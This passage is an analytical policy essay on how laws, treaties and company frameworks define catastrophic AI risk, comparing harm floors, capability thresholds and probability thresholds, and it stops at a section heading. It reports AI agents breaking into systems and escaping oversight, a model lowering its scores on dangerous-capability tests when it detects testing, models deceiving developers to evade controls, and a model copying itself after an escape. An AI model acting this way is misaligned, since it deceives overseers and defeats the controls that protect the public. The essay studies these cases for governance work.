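# Defining catastrophic AI risk by capability, by outcome or by probability

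## What the definition is for and what it must do

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system causes, or helps someone to cause, harm on a very large scale. The usual examples are a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid, and an autonomous system that its operators can no longer stop. The phrase appears in laws, AI companies' safety policies and proposals for treaties, mostly in connection with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There is fairly good agreement about what to worry about, but much less about how to tell when the danger is present. The second problem is harder for any institution with legal powers, because its lawyers have to show that the word "catastrophic" applies before anyone has to comply.

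### Risk, and three places to draw the line

Risk in the safety sense is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Centre for the Governance of AI). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general management standard ISO 31000 instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. That definition can work for a company, but for frontier AI the paper gives priority to the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. An international body has a further reason to do the same, because a definition based on objectives would require it to decide whose objectives count, and governments have very different objectives for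 AI.

A definition of catastrophic AI risk needs to settle both how bad an outcome must be and how likely. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a million people has the same expected toll as the certain death of a hundred (1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100), yet hardly any government would treat the two alike. The three approaches differ in which they measure, severity or likelihood, and in when they measure it.

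An outcome-based definition calls something catastrophic because harm of a stated size, the harm floor, has occurred. One example is an AI incident that has killed more than 50 people, a number taken from California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

A capability-based definition defines catastrophic risk by what a model can do, whether or not it has done any harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which extra duties or powers begin.

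A probability-based definition sets a limit, called a risk threshold, on the estimated likelihood of harm of a stated size. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. For example, if X is a billion dollars, Y is 1, and the chance of such an attack in a given year is 3 per cent without the system, then releasing the system must not push the chance above 4 per cent. The template limits marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it.

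The Frontier Model Forum also uses the term "outcome-based thresholds", but it means a list of outcomes that a developer must prevent, with scenarios in which a model could bring them about. Such a threshold can apply before anyone has died, so it belongs with the forward-looking definitions despite its name.

### Subject matter and trigger

A definition of catastrophic risk can do two jobs in a treaty. It can set the responsible body's remit: what its staff study and what states must report to it. It can also set the trigger, the finding or event that gives the body the legal power to act, for instance to demand access to a model or to order a developer to hold back a release. A careless drafter will use one sentence for both, but a remit does not settle when the body may act, just as a coastguard's responsibility for safety at sea does not settle when its officers may board a ship.

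A treaty could use a threshold of 50 deaths both to define an agency's responsibilities and to trigger its powers. If one article makes the agency responsible for "the risk of AI incidents that kill 50 or more people", the agency can start work on the day the treaty enters into force, because a risk exists before any deaths do. If another article lets the agency suspend a model "once an AI incident has killed 50 people", the agency cannot use that power until 50 people have died. With a contagious pathogen, many more people may be carrying it by then.

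Putting the word "risk" into the second article too, so that the agency may suspend any model that poses "a risk of 50 deaths", would let the agency act in advance. It would also let the agency act against almost any widely used model, because nearly all of them have some chance, however small, of contributing to 50 deaths. The drafter therefore has to specify how much risk is enough, either by stating a likelihood, which makes the trigger probability-based, or by naming an ability that stands in for the likelihood, which makes it capability-based. Adjectives such as "serious" or "material" leave that choice to whoever interprets the treaty. The figure of 50 deaths can still measure severity, but the treaty needs something else as the trigger.

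### A subject without a trigger

No international body currently has the power to stop or delay a frontier model. The closest United Nations body is a panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI outside the military domain. UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory, so its findings do not trigger any action.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The executive summary does not quantify "catastrophic". A drafter can, however, use what the panel calls the evidence dilemma as a general argument against waiting for harm: policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it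 may be too late to make them. The panel also observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds. Companies therefore already have triggers for frontier AI, but the panel notes that they define the thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

Some warnings cannot serve as triggers. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). This is a good reason to have a body, but it would be useless as a trigger because it applies to every frontier model. The panel's later definition of loss of control has a milder version of the same problem. In September, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI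 Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applied the term to cases where people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers can work with that definition, but a government with a company to protect would dispute the word "reliably" by asking how many failed attempts to stop a system are required and who counted them.

People inside the companies want a mechanism as well. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures by an early count. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition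 keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow development down "if it ever becomes necessary". The signatories do not specify the trigger, meaning who would decide that a slowdown had become necessary and on what finding.

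The pressure to write a definition has grown since. The UN AI panel's September brief discussed a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. If the trouble lies in how a company ran its tests rather than in the model, a definition whose trigger describes only models will miss it.

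On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about near misses, events that could have caused catastrophic harm but did not. The American approach so far has been different. In September President Trump brought together several top executives to sign an agreement that dealt mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

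### Consent given in advance

A national regulator can act against a company because the state already has authority over everyone on its territory. An international body has no territory, so it has only the powers that states gave it by treaty, and only over the states that joined. Governments agree to those powers years before they are used, without knowing which model or company they will be used against. This probably makes governments more willing to sign, but it certainly makes it harder for them to comply later.

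For AI, the reluctant state would often be the United States or China. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Either government would be strong enough to ignore an AI agency. Most other countries, the panel adds, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so they could not easily tell who was right in a dispute.

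Such a government would look for the weakest point in the finding against it. It would seldom contest a death toll, but it might well deny that AI caused the deaths. It could dispute a capability finding by challenging the test. An estimated probability would be the easiest to dispute, since the government could commission its own experts and present a lower estimate. A trigger is stronger the more it rests on a procedure that the state accepted before it knew the result and that a competent outsider could repeat.

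Some people doubt that states will ever agree to this. The most popular model is nuclear regulation, and *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported one such appeal in September. Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry considers an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026). This is a serious objection, but it applies more to some definitions than to others. A trigger that only a few very large developers could ever meet would be easier for an inspectorate to police than one that any laboratory with a downloaded model might meet.

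### Five tests for a trigger

*Can outsiders verify it?* An outsider here means an inspector from another country who does not have to take the developer's word. That inspector would struggle to verify it today. According to the panel, companies largely design the methods used to evaluate their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Developers and the governments behind them can game a definition of catastrophic AI risk. Koessler and colleagues list, as one argument against risk thresholds, that they may reward artificially low risk estimates. Unlike the uranium that nuclear inspectors measure, AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. The panel warns that a model could then lower its score on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without human instructions to do so.

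The definition must take effect early enough before any harm for the body applying it to test the model, hear objections and issue an order. If a model first meets the definition the night before its release, there is no time for these steps. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the deadline is earlier. Their developers cannot monitor use or intervene against misuse after publication, so the body needs to act before then, even if the harm would come much later.

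A definition should raise few false alarms and miss few dangerous models. Compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, are the standard example of a definition that can fail on both counts. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models above 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Training compute is easy to measure, so it is easy to verify whether a model exceeds the threshold. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous abilities while sending evaluators many large, harmless ones. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

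When dangerous models are rare, even a test that most people would call good can produce mostly false alarms. The panel's figures for 2025 add up to 107 notable new models worldwide. Suppose exactly one of them was dangerous, and a test always catches a dangerous model but also flags 5 per cent of safe ones. The test would raise about six alarms, five of them false (106 × 0.05 ≈ 5.3). A body that halted a release after every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six and would soon lose its members' confidence. The same error rate might be tolerable if an alarm led only to a closer look.

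*Would states accept it?* The answer depends partly on values, which no measurement can settle. Koessler and colleagues note that any limit on risk involves a judgement about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make that judgement. Acceptance also depends on who appears to gain. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A capability threshold that seemed designed to preserve the lead of two countries would immediately face that objection. Harm floors are easier for states to accept, since no government wants to be seen defending an AI system that has killed 50 people.

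## Defining catastrophe by the harm done

A harm floor is harder to write than it seems, because it needs more than a number of deaths. The drafter must also decide which kinds of harm count, which harms to add together, and how closely an AI model must be tied to them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the best example of these choices because later American texts have borrowed so much of its wording.

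### SB 53, clause by clause

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model acts in one of three ways listed in the bill.

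SB 53 defines a risk, so it can apply to a model that has never hurt anyone. The 50-casualty threshold sets only how severe the feared event must be, and only the word "material" limits how unlikely it may be. That vagueness is tolerable because the definition mostly governs what large developers must write down. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and summarise the assessments when they release a model.

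Deaths and serious injuries appear to go into one total, so an attack that kills 10 people and badly injures 41 would meet the threshold. Counting injuries makes sense for cases such as a chemical attack in a city with good hospitals, where doctors would save many of the victims. But countries would differ on which injuries are serious. Hospital admissions are easy to count, for example, but they can't be used as a measure in places without hospitals.

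The money floor is meant to cover disasters that kill nobody, such as a large cyberattack. SB 53 counts both tangible and intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. If hackers shut a port for a month, most of the cost is lost trade, which may not count as property. The floor is also a fixed sum, although one billion dollars is about 0.003 per cent of a year's output in the United States and half a year's output in a country with a $2 billion economy. A treaty could address this by adding a second floor, set as a share of the affected country's economy.

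The single-incident rule stops anyone from adding up separate harms. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the July 2025 version of the bill was looser, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model defrauds 600 companies of $2 million each, or $1.2 billion in total. That is one scheme, so it passes the floor under the July wording, but under the final wording a lawyer could argue that it was 600 incidents, each far below the floor.

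"Materially contribute" means that the model does not have to be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. This is a sensible choice when the most likely disasters also involve a human attacker.

The three kinds of conduct narrow the definition again. One is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The last is evading the control of the developer or user. Because of the oversight condition, a criminal gang's cyberattack using a frontier model seems to fall outside the definition if a gang member approves every step, however much damage the attack does. The July version would have included it, because it covered models that "conduct or assist in"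 a cyberattack.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This is a rough test of marginal risk, and people will argue over it, since textbooks may contain every fact in a weapons recipe without any one of them containing the recipe. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially, and any lawful activity of the US federal government. Other governments would want that last exemption too, and a treaty that granted it to all of them might never cover state-run laboratories.

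The definition of a frontier model is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so harm from a model trained with less compute does not count, whatever the death toll.

The July version set the threshold at more than 100 people, and by September it was 50. That widened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists them as responses to the bill's opponents: new exemptions, fewer reportable incidents, and a maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million. The definition's wording probably mattered more than the threshold. The phrase about human oversight excludes a whole class of cyberattacks, while few scenarios depend on the choice between 50 and 100, because an engineered pathogen that can kill 51 people can very likely kill 101.

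### New York, Anthropic and Congress

New York started with a stronger law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a human attacker used the model to inflict the harm, it was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

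The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps almost none of this. It uses California's definition nearly word for word, including the figure of 50, and no longer bans deployment. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Anthropic has proposed two versions of the definition for federal law. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) recommended following SB 53 but referred only to "significant death, injury, or damage", without giving a number. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft restored the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The draft would let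 the government block a model only if the risk was "foreseeable and imminent" and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Replacing "material" with "imminent" makes the definition apply later. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen does not pose an imminent risk on the day of its release, because the amateur still needs months in a laboratory. By the time the attack is imminent, the model may have been available for most of a year, and if its weights are public, nobody can withdraw it. The procedure would add more delay. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking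 the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that Congress had by early December: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they rely on harm that has already happened. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Because the public would not yet have used the model, the examiner could use a harm floor to decide what to worry about, but would need a test result or a risk estimate as grounds for refusal. SAFE AI would put government evaluators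 inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That liability would apply only after harm had occurred. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards.

### How large the floor should be

The American thresholds are low compared with those in the wider field. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dealt with harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković treated an event with 10,000 deaths as too small to be a global catastrophe and one with 10 million as large enough. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American ones, since a single death is enough for a "serious incident", as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

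| Text | People | Money | Use of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm to property", no figure | Developer must report to the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Sets the risks that developers assess and disclose |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A court may block the model if the risk is imminent |
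| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Sets the risks that developers assess and disclose |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Developer may not deploy a model with an unreasonable risk of it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Sets which abilities the company tracks |
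| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | Marks out a field of study |

A definition that sets thresholds for both lives and money implies an exchange rate between them. The rate is $20 million per casualty in SB 53 ($1 billion ÷ 50) and $1 million per death in Bostrom and Ćirković. Probably no one chose these rates deliberately, but delegates from poorer countries will notice them, because a low threshold for money combined with a high threshold for lives makes it easier to act for rich property owners than for poor people.

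How high the threshold of harm should be depends on whether it determines which risks an agency covers or when the agency can act. A low threshold for coverage has little downside, except that it includes accidents a national regulator could handle. A threshold of 10 million deaths for action would prevent the agency from acting until that many people had died.

### Counting the harm and finding the cause

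An outsider can check a death toll because hospitals, insurers, journalists and relatives all keep their own records. A government therefore has trouble hiding a large number of deaths, and a foreign inspector can count them without the developer's help. Financial losses are harder to measure precisely, but they can still be audited. The amount of harm, which is half of what a harm floor requires someone to verify, is therefore easier to check than most other things in AI governance.

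Defining catastrophe by the harm done also requires showing that an AI model contributed. An investigator has to establish that the attacker used a model, identify which one, and work out what difference it made. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs or on the attacker's computer. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the developer has no logs. Governments still disagree about how Covid-19 began, after millions of deaths and years of investigation, and trade secrets could make an AI model's role even harder to establish.

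Even with perfect records, the answer may be unsatisfying. In the previous section's example, a model raises the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack from 3 to 4 per cent a year. If the attack happens, the chance that it would not have happened without the model is only 25 per cent ((4 − 3) ÷ 4), assuming that the model never prevents an attack. A court that asked whether the model was more likely than not to have made the difference would say no. It would say the same of every model that less than doubled the risk, although a dozen such models together could do a great deal of damage. "Materially contribute" may be a lower standard, and a treaty should make clear that it is. October's $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was well above the money floor, but people still disagree about how much AI contributed to it.

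A definition based on harm can also leave out some kinds of damage. LawAI notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident seems to treat property as physical objects, so it may not cover a purely digital break-in. The European Commission has tried to close this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines, but these are not binding.

### Staying under the floor

A developer who wants to stay below a harm threshold can divide the harm into separate incidents. If a model causes trouble in twenty countries over six months, the developer can describe twenty local problems, each with its own cause and its own small total. The single-incident rule in SB 53 makes this easier. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July version would make it harder, as would a rule that counts incidents together when they involve the same model and the same kind of behaviour.

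Under SB 53, large developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. They choose which assessments to do, so, as LawAI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. Some incidents never reach the regulator because the definition is unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

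Contesting the cause of the harm is the most respectable method, because the law allows it. The amended RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible, and any fair procedure has to permit that argument. In an international body, however, the developer's government could also make the argument, and could withhold the police files that would settle it.

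### The case for waiting

Some people would accept all these problems and still prefer to wait for harm before regulating, because regulators would then know what went wrong and could write a rule to address it. Rules written beforehand would rely on guesses, and a bad guess could hold back useful technology for years. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes this view to critics of AI safety, who consider the evidence too limited to justify regulation.

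Anthropic once held a moderate version of the same position. In 2024 it commented on SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. A forum post, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, quotes the company as preferring "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant letting developers choose their own precautions and holding them responsible if a catastrophe followed. Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since called for binding regulation without waiting for a catastrophe. In June 2026 he explained that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 so that the evidence they produced could shape later, more precise rules, then wrote that "now the risks are clearly here".

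The threat of liability works well as a deterrent for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for larger ones. If a developer worth $500 billion contributes to a million deaths, and a court values each at $10 million, the damages are $10 trillion and the victims' families can recover at most 5 per cent of them. Liability beyond the first $500 billion gives the company no further reason to be careful.

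A more political argument is that only a crisis produces agreement. States rarely give up power over an important industry because of a forecast. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. American politics in 2026 followed a similar course. On 16 September a coalition led by groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate that the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", along with accounts from whistleblowers, required a strong response. Hashim also thinks that the summer's incidents and warnings from AI company employees transformed the politics of AI safety after the first FRONTIER bill appeared in July.

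This explains well when states sign treaties, but it is a poor reason to write a minimum death toll into one. A government frightened by one disaster will usually want power to prevent the next, and a trigger that required another disaster would waste the chance to grant that power. Crises can also prompt action without being deadly. The incidents in the coalition's letter were mostly cases of models escaping oversight and breaking into computer systems, and they changed the debate without coming near SB 53's casualty threshold. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after scientists had measured a hole in it, without waiting for a count of the resulting cancers.

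The main argument against waiting for harm before acting is that the first event may be impossible to reverse. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus. Infections double every five days, one infected person in a hundred dies, and death comes twenty days after infection. When the death toll reaches 50, about 5,000 people must have been infected twenty days earlier. The total has doubled four times since then, to about 80,000 (50 × 100 × 2⁴). If the threshold is 1,000 deaths, about 1.6 million people have been infected by the time it is reached. Investigators would still have to find out whether an AI model was involved. Suspending the model might prevent a second attack, but it would not stop the first outbreak. Similarly, if a model had escaped its operators' control and copied itself to other computers, ordering the developer to suspend it would not stop the copies.

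Even Newsom, who thought SB 1047 was the wrong law, wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

### Near misses

An outcome-based system can take effect earlier if it also counts near-catastrophes, but SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The amended RAISE Act shortens the 15 days to 72 hours. SB 53 defines four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model are reportable only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI considers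 a judgement that developers cannot make with confidence. Under these definitions, the developer of the most capable model in California might have no duty to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights.

Both legislatures dropped better wording from earlier versions of their bills. The July version of SB 53 made any theft of model weights reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt. The first version of the RAISE Act covered theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls, and models acting on their own without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

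California may now reverse course. An executive order has told state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes a list of events that would be reportable whether or not anyone is harmed:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their theft or alteration
- a model getting around its developer's controls
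- a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

An investigator can observe each of these, so neither side has to estimate a risk to know that a report is due. LawAI would add a broader duty to report near misses and anything else the developer believes is important for public safety. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid the duty by failing to look for them. Reporting would extend to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones and those still in training. The state could compel records and testimony. For the EU, LawAI suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report a problem receive some protection from punishment for it.

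Reporting every escape from a testing environment could give much earlier warning. Suppose that one escape in 200 would end in catastrophe. A body that heard only about catastrophes would miss 199 warnings, on average, before its first report, while one that heard about every escape could investigate the first and see whether escapes were becoming more frequent. Suspending a model after each report would be excessive, but a right to inspect the developer would be proportionate, and governments might accept it more readily because it places so little burden on the company.

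This only partly solves the problem. The first escape still has a one-in-200 chance of being the catastrophe, and that chance will rise if models become more capable. Reports also depend on someone noticing the event and having a duty to report it. If a group tries and fails to make a pathogen with the help of an open-weight model, that is one of the most alarming kinds of near miss, but the only people who know about it are the group's members, who intend to try again.

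## Defining it by what a model can do

A capability-based definition relies on what a model can do, such as how much it could help a group make a pathogen. The developer can find this out before release, whereas a group that tries and fails to make a pathogen will not report it. The definition depends only on the model's abilities, so nobody has to estimate how many people would misuse it. How well the definition works depends heavily on its wording.

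### Five things to name

A capability threshold should name the task, who performs it, the level of success that counts, the baseline for comparison, and the harm it stands for. A weak version leaves most of these out:

> A model crosses the threshold if it gives meaningful uplift to people trying to make biological weapons.

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. A stronger version, with invented numbers, might read:

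> A model crosses the threshold if teams of three biology graduates, using it with its safeguards switched off, complete the agency's test task in at least 25 per cent of attempts and at least three times as often as similar teams with internet access but no AI model released after 2023. The test task must be harmless but as difficult as making a pathogen that could kill 10,000 people.

Suppose 3 out of 40 teams succeed without the model and 10 out of 40 succeed with it. The success rate with the model is 25 per cent, 3.3 times the baseline, so the model crosses the strong threshold. Under the weak threshold, the developer could argue that seven extra successes are not "meaningful", or that real attackers are not biology graduates, and the agency would have no wording to cite in response.

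The choice of people matters because a model can help some people much more than others. It might save a professor a week of work but let a student do something they otherwise couldn't, and there are many more students than professors. If the definition covers a model acting alone, the drafter should specify how much human help is still allowed.

The strong version uses two numbers for success because either one alone can be misleading. If the success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, it triples, but almost every team still fails. A 25 per cent success rate is no evidence that a model adds risk if teams without it do just as well.

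The baseline needs a date. If it is "existing tools", each model is compared with the previous one. Five models in a row could each raise the success rate by half, so none would triple it, but together they would multiply it by 7.6 (1.5⁵). Fixing the baseline to a particular year prevents this, although testers will find it harder every year to recreate an internet without newer AI.

Testers use the named harm to choose tasks. Without it, a developer could test its model on a mild toxin, and an agency could count food poisoning as a biological weapon.

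A developer can still aim for 24 per cent, but a dispute over one percentage point is much narrower than a dispute over what "meaningful" means.

### The Seoul commitments and what followed

Company thresholds became an international expectation at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation.

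"Intolerable" describes a level of risk, but the companies mostly answered with lists of capabilities, probably because testing for an ability is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. The researchers scored written promises, not practice, and expected a young industry to do badly by that standard.

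Stelling and colleagues' findings on numbers are more useful to a drafter than the overall scores. They found no company that expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Meta did best at defining a tolerance, with 22 per cent, and most companies scored below 10 per cent. Some gave only one of the two. xAI, for example, named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but gave no acceptable likelihood. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and "meaningful uplift" was a typical phrase.

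A company can also delete a threshold. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, dropped them. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A treaty could prevent this by having its members, rather than companies, decide on amendments.

### Anthropic's revisions

Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds came with a promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

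Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument for a company to make. It is also a good argument for a treaty, since under a shared trigger a company could no longer cite its competitors as a reason not to pause.

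The thresholds have kept changing. Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, "to better track the threat model of concern", and has had even more trouble with the one for automated AI research. A model would meet the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

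"Doubled" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. In April the company clarified that it meant the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic admits in its changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

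On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true because the second route concerns a company's rate of progress, not any single model. An inspector who tested only the model would therefore miss that the company had met the threshold, so inspectors enforcing a treaty that used this threshold would also need access to the company's research records.

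In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in August that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's November disclosure counts against this prediction, but the company's repeated rewording of its thresholds shows why people make it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a rule or weakens it when the same company writes and applies the rule.

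### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

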